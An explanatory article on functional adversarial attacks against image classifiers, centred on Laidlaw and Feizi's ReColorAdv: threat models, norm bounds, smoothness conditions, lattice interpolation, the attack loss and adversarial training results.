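# Smooth color-function attacks on image classifiers: ReColorAdv and training against it

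## What does a pixel norm bound, and what does it leave out?

Smooth color-function attacks make an image classifier fail by recoloring the picture. The attacker chooses one rule for mapping old colors to new ones and applies it to every pixel, so two pixels that matched before still match afterwards. The main example is ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. Most earlier attacks changed each pixel separately and limited the size of each change. Researchers developed recoloring attacks because they were dissatisfied with that limit.

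An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The program receives the picture as a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each between 0 and 255. Many papers divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why they give sizes such as 8/255, meaning eight levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a broad definition of an adversarial example as an input designed to make a program err. They note that most research uses the term more narrowly, for a picture that the classifier gets right, plus a small change that makes it go wrong. They trace the narrow sense to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that tiny changes to pixel values could flip a leading network's label for a photograph,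 while people typically saw no difference.

A study of attacks on classifiers needs a threat model, which is the set of changed inputs that an attacker may produce from a given input. Without one, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The study also has to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses only the network's answers, or attacks a substitute network and hopes that the result carries over. ReColorAdv is a white-box attack, as are most of the attacks that researchers use to test defenses, because a defense that works only while its design is secret gives little protection.

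### The additive threat model

Write a picture as a list of values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Under an additive threat model the attacker adds a separate change $\delta_i$ to each value, and a norm, which is a measure of the size of a whole list of numbers, bounds the changes:

$$t(x) = \{(x_1+\delta_1, \dots, x_n+\delta_n) \;:\; \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the three norms in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every channel of every pixel by up to eight levels. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and a bound on it allows a large change in a few places or small changes in many. The L0 norm counts the changed values, regardless of how much each one changed.

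L-infinity and L2 budgets allow different changes to an image. CIFAR-10, the standard test collection in this field, consists of 32 by 32 pixel color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual budgets there are 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2. Changing every number by the full L-infinity budget gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well over the L2 budget. Changing a single red value from 0 to 1 stays within the L2 budget but is about 32 times the L-infinity budget.

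### Finding an attack, and training against it

The attacker now has to find a harmful $\delta$ inside the budget. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker starts from a random point inside the allowed set $S$, computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each value, moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips whatever has strayed outside the budget:

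$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big).$$

A handful of repetitions is often enough. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

The same procedure supplies a defense. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each batch of pictures with PGD against the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula:

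$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The formula does not require $S$ to be a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues wanted $S$ to capture which images look alike, used L-infinity in their own experiments, and named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later work. ReColorAdv fits the same formula with a different choice of $S$.

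Their CIFAR-10 results include clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy under a stated attack. Every later experiment reports both. Their wide network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 45.8% against a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps and 50.0% against one of seven steps. It was 64.2% in a black-box test, where the seven steps were computed on an independently trained copy of the network.

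A robust accuracy figure means little unless it is reported with the attack used to measure it. It is always an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 published defenses that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

The lost clean accuracy turned out to be something a trainer can adjust. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts, the pictures that the network gets wrong anyway and those that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a wrong answer. Their training method, TRADES, penalizes each part separately. With $g$ for the network, it minimizes

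$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(g(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(g(x), g(x'))\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the allowed changes to $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures, and the second rewards giving the same answer before and after an attack. Raising $1/\lambda$ from 1 to 6 moved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.64% down to 84.92% and robust accuracy, under 20 PGD steps with a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), from 49.14% up to 56.61%.

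Since then, progress has come largely from larger networks and more training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a much larger network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

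### Why the budget has to be small

The limit is only 8 levels out of 255 because the pixels can move independently. Suppose a gray animal with a value of 120 stands against a wall at 160. An attacker with a budget of 25 levels can raise the animal by 20 and lower the wall by 20, which erases the outline. The same attacker can cover a plain blue sky with a checkerboard whose squares differ by 50 levels. With a budget of 8 levels, the attacker can erase an edge of at most 16 levels, and the strongest checkerboard has the same contrast. As Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture uniformly gray, which defeats any classifier and any person. The limit has to rule out these worst cases, but because the norm measures only the size of each change, it also rules out harmless changes of the same size.

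Darkening a photograph can exceed a pixel norm bound while preserving the shapes in it. Multiplying every value by 0.9 lowers a bright value of 250 to 225, a change of 25 levels, or about three times the usual L-infinity budget. Every value above 80 changes by more than eight levels, so almost any daylight photograph falls outside the bound. A CIFAR-10 image with all its values around 0.5 moves an L2 distance of about 2.8, which also exceeds the budget of 1. Yet a gray animal at 120 against a wall at 160 becomes 108 against 144, so its outline stays in place and keeps nine tenths of its contrast. Equal pixels remain equal, and the order of shades from light to dark is unchanged.

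Laidlaw and Feizi's functional threat model applies one function to every pixel and bounds that function, allowing each RGB channel to change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255. They argue that a uniform change this large can be nearly invisible because it preserves the dependencies between pixels that separate changes destroy.

### Other gaps between norms and eyes

Pixel norms are a poor match for human vision on small shifts as well as on brightness. Hardly anyone will notice if a picture moves sideways by one pixel, but wherever there is detail, most of its values change, many of them by a lot. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this in an attack called StAdv, which leaves colors alone and moves each pixel a short way along a flow field, a map of small displacements. A penalty grows when neighboring pixels move differently.

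L2 distance can also understate a visible change. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring alters a picture's appearance a great deal but produces only a small L2 distance from the original. They attribute this to the way per-pixel measures treat pixels as independent of one another. They propose LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network, normalizes the activations in each layer, and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are. They tested such distances on 484,000 human judgments, mostly about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and the network-based distances agreed with people much better than the older formulas did. Work on attacks has since used LPIPS as a stand-in for human judgment, though it is itself a neural network and only approximates that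 judgment.

Gilmer and colleagues think that raising the budget under the same norm would not work, because images at one fixed distance from an original include some that look plainly different and some that take a long time to tell apart from it. Still, there was a reason to choose L-infinity. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares handwritten digits and shows that L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L2 can all place two different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. L-infinity avoids this mistake because two different digits nearly always differ by the full range of brightness at some pixel.

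### Unnoticed changes and unchanged labels

Goodfellow's test with the digits concerns whether a small distance guarantees the same label, while the one-pixel shift concerns whether people notice a change. Discussions of adversarial examples often conflate these questions, but they lead to different threat models. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) separate them in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. A perceptual threat model contains the changes that people cannot see, while an unrestricted one contains every image that people put in one class and the classifier puts in another. A bright sticker that fools the classifier when placed next to a banana is easy to see, but people still recognize the banana, so the image belongs only to the unrestricted set.

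Whether an attacker's changes must be invisible or only preserve the label depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe somebody who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will put up with odd cropping or a strange border as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the changes. They also looked for a real system whose attacker would need undetectable changes, and at the time found no convincing case. Label preservation therefore seems the better criterion for security. Invisibility is still useful in training, because a change that nobody can see is very unlikely to have altered what the picture shows, so the original label is safe to reuse.

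The 8/255 budget does not always satisfy even the weaker demand that the label stay intact. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network, and asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions. Of these, 727 counted as invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four gave the right label and no person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. If people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%.

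The exact share deserves little weight because the three people were all on the research team and the pictures are tiny. Strongly trained networks probably also make the problem worse, because they are harder to fool and attacks on them end up drawing features of another class. Still, the finding means that the standard L-infinity set leaves out a mild darkening that no one would call a different picture, while including some pictures that no longer match their labels.

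### Several threat models at once

If no single norm covers the changes that matter, a classifier has to withstand several kinds of attack, and measuring its robust accuracy against each one separately is not enough. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, observe that a defense built for one type of change typically guarantees nothing against others and has sometimes made a network more vulnerable to them. The measure they consider most natural for security assumes an attacker who tries every type on each picture and uses whichever works. The corresponding score is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every attack in a set. It can be far lower than the separate scores. A network that classifies 60% of pictures correctly under recoloring and 60% under pixel noise has a union accuracy of 60% if the same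 pictures fail under both attacks, but only 20% if no picture fails under both.

The experiments that report union accuracy for recoloring use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and colleagues made ImageNet-100 by taking every tenth class of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in a thousand classes. ImageNet-100's pictures are many times the size of CIFAR-10's and closer to what an ordinary camera produces.

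## How can a bounded, smooth color function define an attack?

The functional threat model is easiest to define beside the additive one. Let each $x_i$ now stand for a whole pixel color, meaning three numbers between 0 and 1. The picture $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ then becomes

$$\text{additive: } (x_1+\delta_1, \dots, x_n+\delta_n) \qquad \text{functional: } (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

Here $f$ is the color function. In the additive case a norm limits $\delta$. In the functional case Laidlaw and Feizi limit the attacker to a family $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted functions, so the set of pictures that the attacker can produce from $x$ is

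$$t_{\text{func}}(x) = \{(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)) \;:\; f \in \mathcal{F}\}.$$

Since $f$ takes only a color as input, an attacker cannot use it to draw a checkerboard on a plain blue sky. But because it takes all three channels together, it is more flexible than the separate red, green and blue curves in photo-editing software. For example, it can lower the red value of a strong red such as (200, 40, 40) without changing the red value of a light gray such as (200, 200, 200). A separate red curve would have to change both red values equally.

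Laidlaw and Feizi's definition excludes very little on its own. It applies to any input made up of features, and a pixel's color is only one possible feature. If the feature also included the pixel's position, $f$ could change each pixel differently, and every additive attack would count as a functional one. The main restrictions come from using color alone as the feature and from the choice of $\mathcal{F}$.

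### A cap on the shift, and a limit on how it varies

Write $s(c) = f(c) - c$ for the color shift, the amount by which the function moves color $c$. The first condition caps its size:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{diff}} = \{f \;:\; |s(c)| \le \epsilon \text{ for every color } c\}.$$

In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi cap the change to each channel at 0.1. They note that a cap alone still allows functions that move similar colors in very different ways. If every pixel in a picture has a slightly different color, any additive changes $\delta_i$ of at most 0.1 per channel can be written as a function $f(x_i) = x_i + \delta_i$ in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{diff}}$. For that picture, a functional threat model with only a cap is equivalent to an L-infinity attack with a budget of about 25/255, three times the usual one. A photographed sky, for example, usually contains slightly different blues, so an attacker could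 cover it in speckle by brightening the lighter ones and darkening the rest.

The second condition prevents this by comparing the shifts of similar colors:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{smooth}} = \{f \;:\; \|c - c'\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \|s(c) - s(c')\| \le \epsilon_{\text{smooth}}\}.$$

The shifts of any two colors within a radius $r$ of each other can differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$. If the function lightens green, it has to lighten yellow-green by a similar amount. This condition is looser than smoothness in calculus, because it allows a sudden jump of up to $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ in the shift between two almost identical colors. ReColorAdv avoids such jumps by storing $f$ on a lattice of colors and interpolating between them. It also replaces the hard limit with a smoothness penalty in the attack's loss.

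ReColorAdv limits how much each pixel can change, although recoloring attacks are often described as replacing that limit with smoothness. It uses smoothness to justify a looser limit, 0.1 in RGB compared with 8/255 (about 0.03) for the usual L-infinity attack. Every image it produces in RGB therefore lies inside an ordinary L-infinity set with a budget of 0.1. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduces another recoloring attack, lists ReColorAdv among the "unrestricted" attacks, a name that fits some related attacks much better. Before publication, the meta-reviewer at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked Laidlaw and Feizi to explain how their approach differs from unconstrained adversarial examples. The plainest difference is the per-pixel limit.

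Neither the set of allowed recolorings nor the usual set of L-infinity changes contains the other. Darkening a daylight photograph by a tenth breaks the 8/255 L-infinity limit but stays within the functional one. Adding faint noise to a perfectly uniform wall can stay within the L-infinity limit but breaks the functional one. An attacker who combines both kinds of change can therefore produce images that neither allows alone, as Laidlaw and Feizi prove for a simple case.

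### How quickly the shift can change from color to color

The smoothness condition mentions only colors within $r$ of each other, but it also restrains colors that are further apart. Take two colors at a distance $D$ and draw a straight line between them. Mark points along the line so that no step is longer than $r$, which takes $\lceil D/r \rceil$ steps, that is, $D/r$ rounded up. The shift can change by at most $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ at each step, and by the triangle inequality the total change is no more than the sum of the steps:

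$$\|s(c) - s(c')\| \;\le\; \lceil D/r \rceil \, \epsilon_{\text{smooth}}.$$

The cap also keeps two shifts from differing by more than $2\epsilon$ in any channel, since each lies between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. The chained limit is tighter for close colors, but when two colors are far enough apart, the cap is tighter and the attacker can shift them in opposite directions by the full $\epsilon$.

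A grayscale image is the simplest case because its shades lie along one axis, from black at 0 to white at 1. Placing 25 evenly spaced points on this axis creates 24 cells, each about 10.6 levels wide on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the shifts at neighboring points may differ by at most 0.02, with linear interpolation in between. If an attacker darkens one shade by the full 0.1 and lightens another by the full 0.1, their shifts differ by 0.2, so the shades must be at least ten cells apart. That is about 106 levels, or 42% of the range. For example, a dark gray at 53 can go down to about 28 while a light gray at 159 goes up to about 185, but the shift must change gradually across the shades between them, and the shade halfway, at 106, stays the same.

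With the same numbers, the cap alone still lets the attacker erase the outline of the gray animal at 120 in front of the wall at 160. The neighbor limit prevents this. The two shades are 3.8 cells apart, so their shifts can differ by at most about 0.075, or 19 levels, and the contrast can shrink only from 40 levels to about 21. In general, the limit keeps the contrast between any two shades between 52% and 148% of its original value, so different shades stay different and keep their order from dark to light.

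Without the cap, the smoothness requirement would still allow large color changes. For example, multiplying every shade by 0.6 passes the neighbor limit, because the shift goes evenly from 0 at black to −0.4 at white and changes by less than 0.017 per cell. But it turns white into a medium gray, 102 levels darker.

The same reasoning applies to color images, but ReColorAdv measures the difference between two shifts as the straight-line distance over all three channels. If the shifts in all three channels go from −0.1 to +0.1 while only the amount of red in the original color changes, the difference is about 0.35, which takes 18 cells at 0.02 per cell. An attacker can therefore vary the shift quickly in one channel or more slowly in several.

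### Why the limit falls on the shift rather than on the function

There is a more familiar way to make a function well behaved, which is to bound how far apart it can send two inputs relative to how far apart they started. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz bound:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{lips}} = \{f \;:\; \|f(c) - f(c')\| \le \kappa \, \|c - c'\| \}.$$

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that similar colors stay similar. Laidlaw and Feizi considered it but rejected it because it admits constant functions. The bound limits how much a function can increase contrast but not how much it can reduce it. A function that maps every color to the same gray erases the image, yet it satisfies the bound for any $\kappa$ because the distance between any two outputs is zero.

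The cap excludes constant functions, since black and white can't both become the same gray if no shade may move by more than 0.1. But it still allows a function to merge a narrower range of shades. Let $f$ send every shade from 0.45 to 0.65 to 0.55, raise everything darker by 0.1, and lower everything lighter by 0.1. No shade moves more than 0.1, and $f$ satisfies the Lipschitz bound with $\kappa = 1$. Yet every gray between about 115 and 165 becomes 140, and the animal disappears into the wall. Lowering $\kappa$ below 1 doesn't help, because then even the function that leaves every color alone violates the bound, and the attacker would have to reduce the contrast of every picture.

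The smoothness condition rules out the flat stretch because it limits how quickly the shift can change. Over that stretch the shift falls from +0.1 to −0.1 within a fifth of the axis, which is fewer than five cells, while the illustrative limit requires ten. In general, two colors that are $D$ apart merge when their shifts differ by exactly $D$, so the condition prevents two colors at distance $r$ from merging only if $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ is smaller than $r$. If it is equal or larger, constant functions also satisfy $\mathcal{F}_{\text{smooth}}$. Laidlaw and Feizi's general definition doesn't fix $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ or $r$, so the advantage over a Lipschitz bound depends on choosing them sensibly.

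### Neighbors in color and neighbors in the picture

In research on adversarial examples, "smooth" usually describes how an attack's changes vary across positions in the image. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found no established way to measure this smoothness and proposed some measures. One blurs the pattern of changes and records how much the blurring alters it, because blurring hardly alters a smooth pattern. Another predicts the change at each pixel from the values and slopes at the surrounding pixels.

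Both would score some very smooth color functions poorly. For example, multiplying every value in a fine black-and-white checkerboard by 0.9 leaves the black squares at 0 and lowers the white squares by 0.1, so the changes themselves form a checkerboard, which is a very rough pattern. The color function is still very smooth, because its shift grows evenly from black to white.

StAdv, the pixel-moving attack by Xiao and colleagues, also measures smoothness over positions. If $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$ is the displacement of pixel $p$ across and down, its penalty is

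$$\sum_{p}\;\sum_{q \text{ next to } p} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}.$$

ReColorAdv's penalty has nearly the same form, as Laidlaw and Feizi acknowledge, but it adds up differences between the shifts of neighboring colors. Two patches of the same red must therefore shift alike even in opposite corners of a picture, where a penalty on neighboring pixels would not connect them. Adjacent red and green pixels can shift quite differently because their colors are far apart, although a position-based penalty would push them to shift alike.

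*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an additive attack that falls somewhere between the two. Its changes are smooth over flat areas but may be noisy over texture and sharp across edges. A smooth color function produces much the same pattern without locating edges, because a flat area holds nearly equal colors and an edge usually separates different ones. The main difference is that the additive attack can change two flat areas of the same color differently.

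### Earlier recolorings as special cases

Several groups attacked classifiers with uniform color changes before ReColorAdv, and Laidlaw and Feizi point out that three of those attacks fit their definition. Each uses a very small family $\mathcal{F}$.

The oldest of the three has no free parameters. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, replaced each channel value $c$ with $1 - c$, as in a photographic negative. Their traffic-sign network's accuracy fell from 98.54% on color pictures to 12.66% on the negatives. The accuracy of ten people who matched the same kinds of pictures to the list of signs fell from 98.48% to 97.31%. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy than the traffic-sign network, and the deepest one dropped from 84.01% to 47.88%. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that this is because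 CIFAR-10 shows objects such as birds in many colors, while traffic signs of one type all look alike.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker two numbers to choose. They convert the picture to HSV, which describes a color by its hue (a position on the color wheel, from 0 to 1 and back to the start), its saturation (how colorful it is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue levels). Every pixel then gets the same change:

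$$f(h, s, v) = \big((h + \delta_H) \bmod 1,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(s + \delta_S, 0, 1),\;\; v\big).$$

The attack keeps the value fixed to preserve the object's shape, on the grounds that people name things by shape more than by color. It draws a random hue shift and a random saturation shift, tries the result on the classifier, and repeats up to 1,000 times. The saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each attempt, so the attack favors images that are neither washed out nor garish.

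This crude procedure reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%, and more than 14% of the pictures fooled the network on the first try, when only their hue was changed. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 45.8% accurate against L-infinity noise but only 8.4% accurate against this attack. Hosseini and Poovendran also trained a network on a mixture of original and randomly shifted pictures. It scored 89.9% on clean pictures and 69.1% under the attack, though they expected it to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object.

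The third case is an affine change, which scales and then offsets every value: $f(c) = \alpha c + \beta$, with $\alpha$ close to 1 and $\beta$ close to 0. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used it mostly on MNIST, a collection of small gray pictures of handwritten digits. The slightly darker or grayer digits are not themselves adversarial examples, since the networks still classify nearly all of them correctly. A separate additive attack then looks for a small change to the recolored digit. It succeeds far more easily than on the original, even against networks with adversarial training or with mathematical guarantees for the training pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that such training protects the neighborhood of the training pictures, and that a shift in contrast is enough to leave it. In support, they found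 that networks tend to be less robust on test pictures that lie further from their nearest training pictures, measured in a network's internal activations.

All three attacks are special cases of the functional threat model, but the cap and the smoothness condition would exclude some of them from ReColorAdv. Inversion moves black by the full range, and its shift changes by 0.083 per cell on the 25-point axis, four times the illustrative smoothness limit. A hue shift of half a turn makes red cyan, which a cap of 0.1 would not allow. The hue and saturation attack is smooth in HSV, apart from the clipping, but not always in RGB. Two grays that look identical may have slight blue and red tints, and adding the same amount of saturation makes one bluer and the other redder. A mild affine change satisfies both conditions. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and no offset, its shift varies by about 0.004 per cell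 and never exceeds the cap.

Laidlaw and Feizi make a related complaint about how the older attacks look, citing green skies, purple fields of grass and inverted street signs. They describe their contribution as the general framework and the much less visible changes it allows.

Some later recoloring attacks treat different parts of an image differently. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses a segmentation network to divide the image into regions and draws a random color shift for each kind of region. People keep their original colors. Sky, water and vegetation may change only within ranges that look natural for them, and everything else may change freely, except that lightness stays fixed throughout. The same brown can therefore shift one way in a tree and another way in a wooden table, which no function of color alone permits. The attack can also leave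 a face untouched while recoloring a wall of nearly the same shade. A single smooth function has to shift both by similar amounts, so it relies on its cap on color changes to keep skin looking natural.

### Sound, text and other inputs

The definition isn't specific to images, and Laidlaw and Feizi list other uses for it without testing any. An attack on audio might raise the volume of a whole clip or change the speaker's accent. An attack on text might replace a word with a synonym throughout a document. Somebody trying to get past a fraud detector might alter all of their financial activities in the same way. Laidlaw and Feizi also suggest that large uniform changes could work better on physical objects, since a camera's surroundings may hide tiny changes to single pixels. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought the definition was general and flexible but wanted to see more than one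 instance of it.

Some later attacks resemble these suggestions, although they come from other lines of work. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) collects word swaps that have flipped a classifier's decision and turns each into a rule, such as changing "good" before a noun to "fantastic" wherever it occurs. This is the functional idea, since every occurrence of the same word changes in the same way. Another successful rule changes "first" to "second", which alters a sentence's meaning. Applying a swap consistently doesn't keep the change small, so text would need its own version of the cap, presumably some measure of distance between meanings.

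Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) built a speech attack called *SMACK* that changes prosody, the rhythm and melody of a voice, without adding noise. It had a mean success rate of 84.9% against transcription systems and 99.2% against systems that identify the speaker, and most of the 168 people in a listening study found its output more natural than that of two noise-based attacks. *SMACK* is not strictly a functional attack, because its prosody settings vary along the recording, so the same sound can change differently at two moments. Changing the accent of the whole clip would be closer to Laidlaw and Feizi's idea. Yu and colleagues report that researchers had used accent to enlarge training sets but had not yet explored using it to make stealthy adversarial audio.

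## How does ReColorAdv find a harmful color function?

ReColorAdv uses PGD, the same step-and-clip search that additive attacks use to find harmful pixel noise. It adjusts a stored list of replacement colors, which determines the new picture, rather than adjusting the pixels directly.

### The lattice

A color function needs a value for each of the about 16.8 million possible colors on the 0 to 255 scale. Laidlaw and Feizi store the function only at the points of a lattice. In RGB, the lattice has 25 evenly spaced levels each of red, green and blue, for a total of 15,625 points. At each point $g_j$, the attack stores the replacement color $\theta_j = f(g_j)$ as three numbers, so the search adjusts $25^3 \times 3 = 46{,}875$ numbers.

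ReColorAdv's color function acts on all three channel values together, so the shift in a color's red value can depend on its green and blue values too. This takes more numbers than adjusting each channel separately, which would need only 75 for three curves with 25 points each. One NeurIPS reviewer of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper thought the attack adjusted the brightness of each channel independently, and asked whether it would also work on all three values together.

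ReColorAdv can also work in CIELUV, a color space in which L gives the lightness and U and V together give the hue and colorfulness. Pairs of colors that are equally far apart in CIELUV look roughly equally different to people. The attack converts each pixel to CIELUV, applies the function, and converts the result back to RGB for the network. The CIELUV lattice has 16 levels of L and 32 each of U and V, for a total of 16,384 points and 49,152 stored numbers.

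### Colors between the lattice points

Most pixels have colors that fall between lattice points. For these, ReColorAdv uses trilinear interpolation, which averages the stored values at the eight corners of the lattice cube around the color, with more weight on the nearer corners.

Take a brown with red 153, green 102 and blue 51, which is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) on the 0 to 1 scale. Each axis has 24 cells, so multiplying by 24 gives the brown's position on the lattice, (14.4, 9.6, 4.8). Counting the points from zero, it lies four tenths of the way from point 14 to point 15 on the red axis, six tenths of the way from 9 to 10 on the green axis, and eight tenths of the way from 4 to 5 on the blue axis. The weight of a corner is the product of three such fractions. For the corner (15, 10, 5) it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192, and for the opposite corner (14, 9, 4) it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. Suppose that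 at some moment in the search the eight corners have these red shifts:

| Corner (red, green, blue) | Weight | Red shift | Weight × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 9, 4) | 0.048 | +0.05 | 0.0024 |
| (14, 9, 5) | 0.192 | +0.06 | 0.0115 |
| (14, 10, 4) | 0.072 | +0.04 | 0.0029 |
| (14, 10, 5) | 0.288 | +0.05 | 0.0144 |
| (15, 9, 4) | 0.032 | +0.07 | 0.0022 |
| (15, 9, 5) | 0.128 | +0.08 | 0.0102 |
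| (15, 10, 4) | 0.048 | +0.06 | 0.0029 |
| (15, 10, 5) | 0.192 | +0.10 | 0.0192 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.0658 |

The brown's red value rises by 0.0658, or about 17 levels, from 153 to 170. The same weights give its green and blue shifts.

The example averages shifts, although ReColorAdv stores new colors and averages those. The two calculations agree because the weights also reproduce the original color from its corners, $\sum_j w_j g_j = c$. (On the red axis, 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 15 = 14.4.) It follows that

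$$s(c) = f(c) - c = \sum_j w_j \theta_j - \sum_j w_j g_j = \sum_j w_j (\theta_j - g_j) = \sum_j w_j\, s(g_j).$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the shift of any color is a weighted average of the eight corner shifts and cannot exceed the largest of them. This is why Laidlaw and Feizi can write the cap as a condition on lattice points only. If the attack clips the shifts at the 15,625 lattice points to between −0.1 and +0.1 in every channel, the shifts of all 16.8 million colors stay within that range.

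### The loss, and a sign that looks wrong

The search needs a number that falls as the network gets closer to a mistake. ReColorAdv computes one from the logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Write $g(\tilde x)_i$ for the score of class $i$ on the recolored picture and $y$ for the true label. A loss that does the job is

$$\max\Big(g(\tilde x)_y - \max_{i \ne y} g(\tilde x)_i,\; 0\Big).$$

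If a picture of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the next highest class, the loss is 5. The loss falls as the recoloring lowers the cat score or raises the dog score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. It stays at zero when "dog" scores higher, so making the network more confident in its mistake doesn't reduce the loss further.

The formula that Laidlaw and Feizi print in the published paper subtracts in the opposite order:

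$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f, x) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne y}\big(g(\tilde x)_i - g(\tilde x)_y\big),\; 0\Big).$$

For the cat this gives 4 − 9 = −5, which the outer maximum raises to 0, the lowest value the loss can take. ReColorAdv minimizes its loss, so if the formula is taken literally, the attack would leave every correctly classified picture unchanged and push the network toward the right answer on misclassified ones. That could not have lowered any network's accuracy, so the experiments must have used the first order.

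The slip probably arose because the loss was originally written for targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. The printed formula is correct if $y$ stands for that class. Laidlaw and Feizi took the loss from a paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who called it $f_6$. An earlier version of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper named $f_6$ without writing it out. The reviewer who had asked about the channels knew the literature fairly well but did not recognize the name, and the published version includes the formula.

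### The search itself

ReColorAdv adds the smoothness penalty to this loss. With $\mathcal{N}(g_j)$ for the neighbors of the lattice point $g_j$, it looks for

$$\min_{f}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f, x) + \lambda \sum_{g_j}\, \sum_{g_k \in \mathcal{N}(g_j)} \big\| s(g_j) - s(g_k) \big\|_2, \qquad \lambda = 0.05,$$

among the functions that obey the cap. Each step starts by working out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each stored number. The adversarial part of the loss depends on a lattice point only through the pixels whose colors lie around it. In RGB,

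$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_{p} w_j(x_p)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \tilde x_p},$$

where $w_j(x_p)$ is the weight of lattice point $j$ in the color of pixel $p$. Two similar blues in opposite corners of a picture therefore contribute to the same stored numbers. If the network would be easier to fool with one of them darker and the other lighter, their contributions largely cancel out, whereas an additive attack could simply change them in opposite directions.

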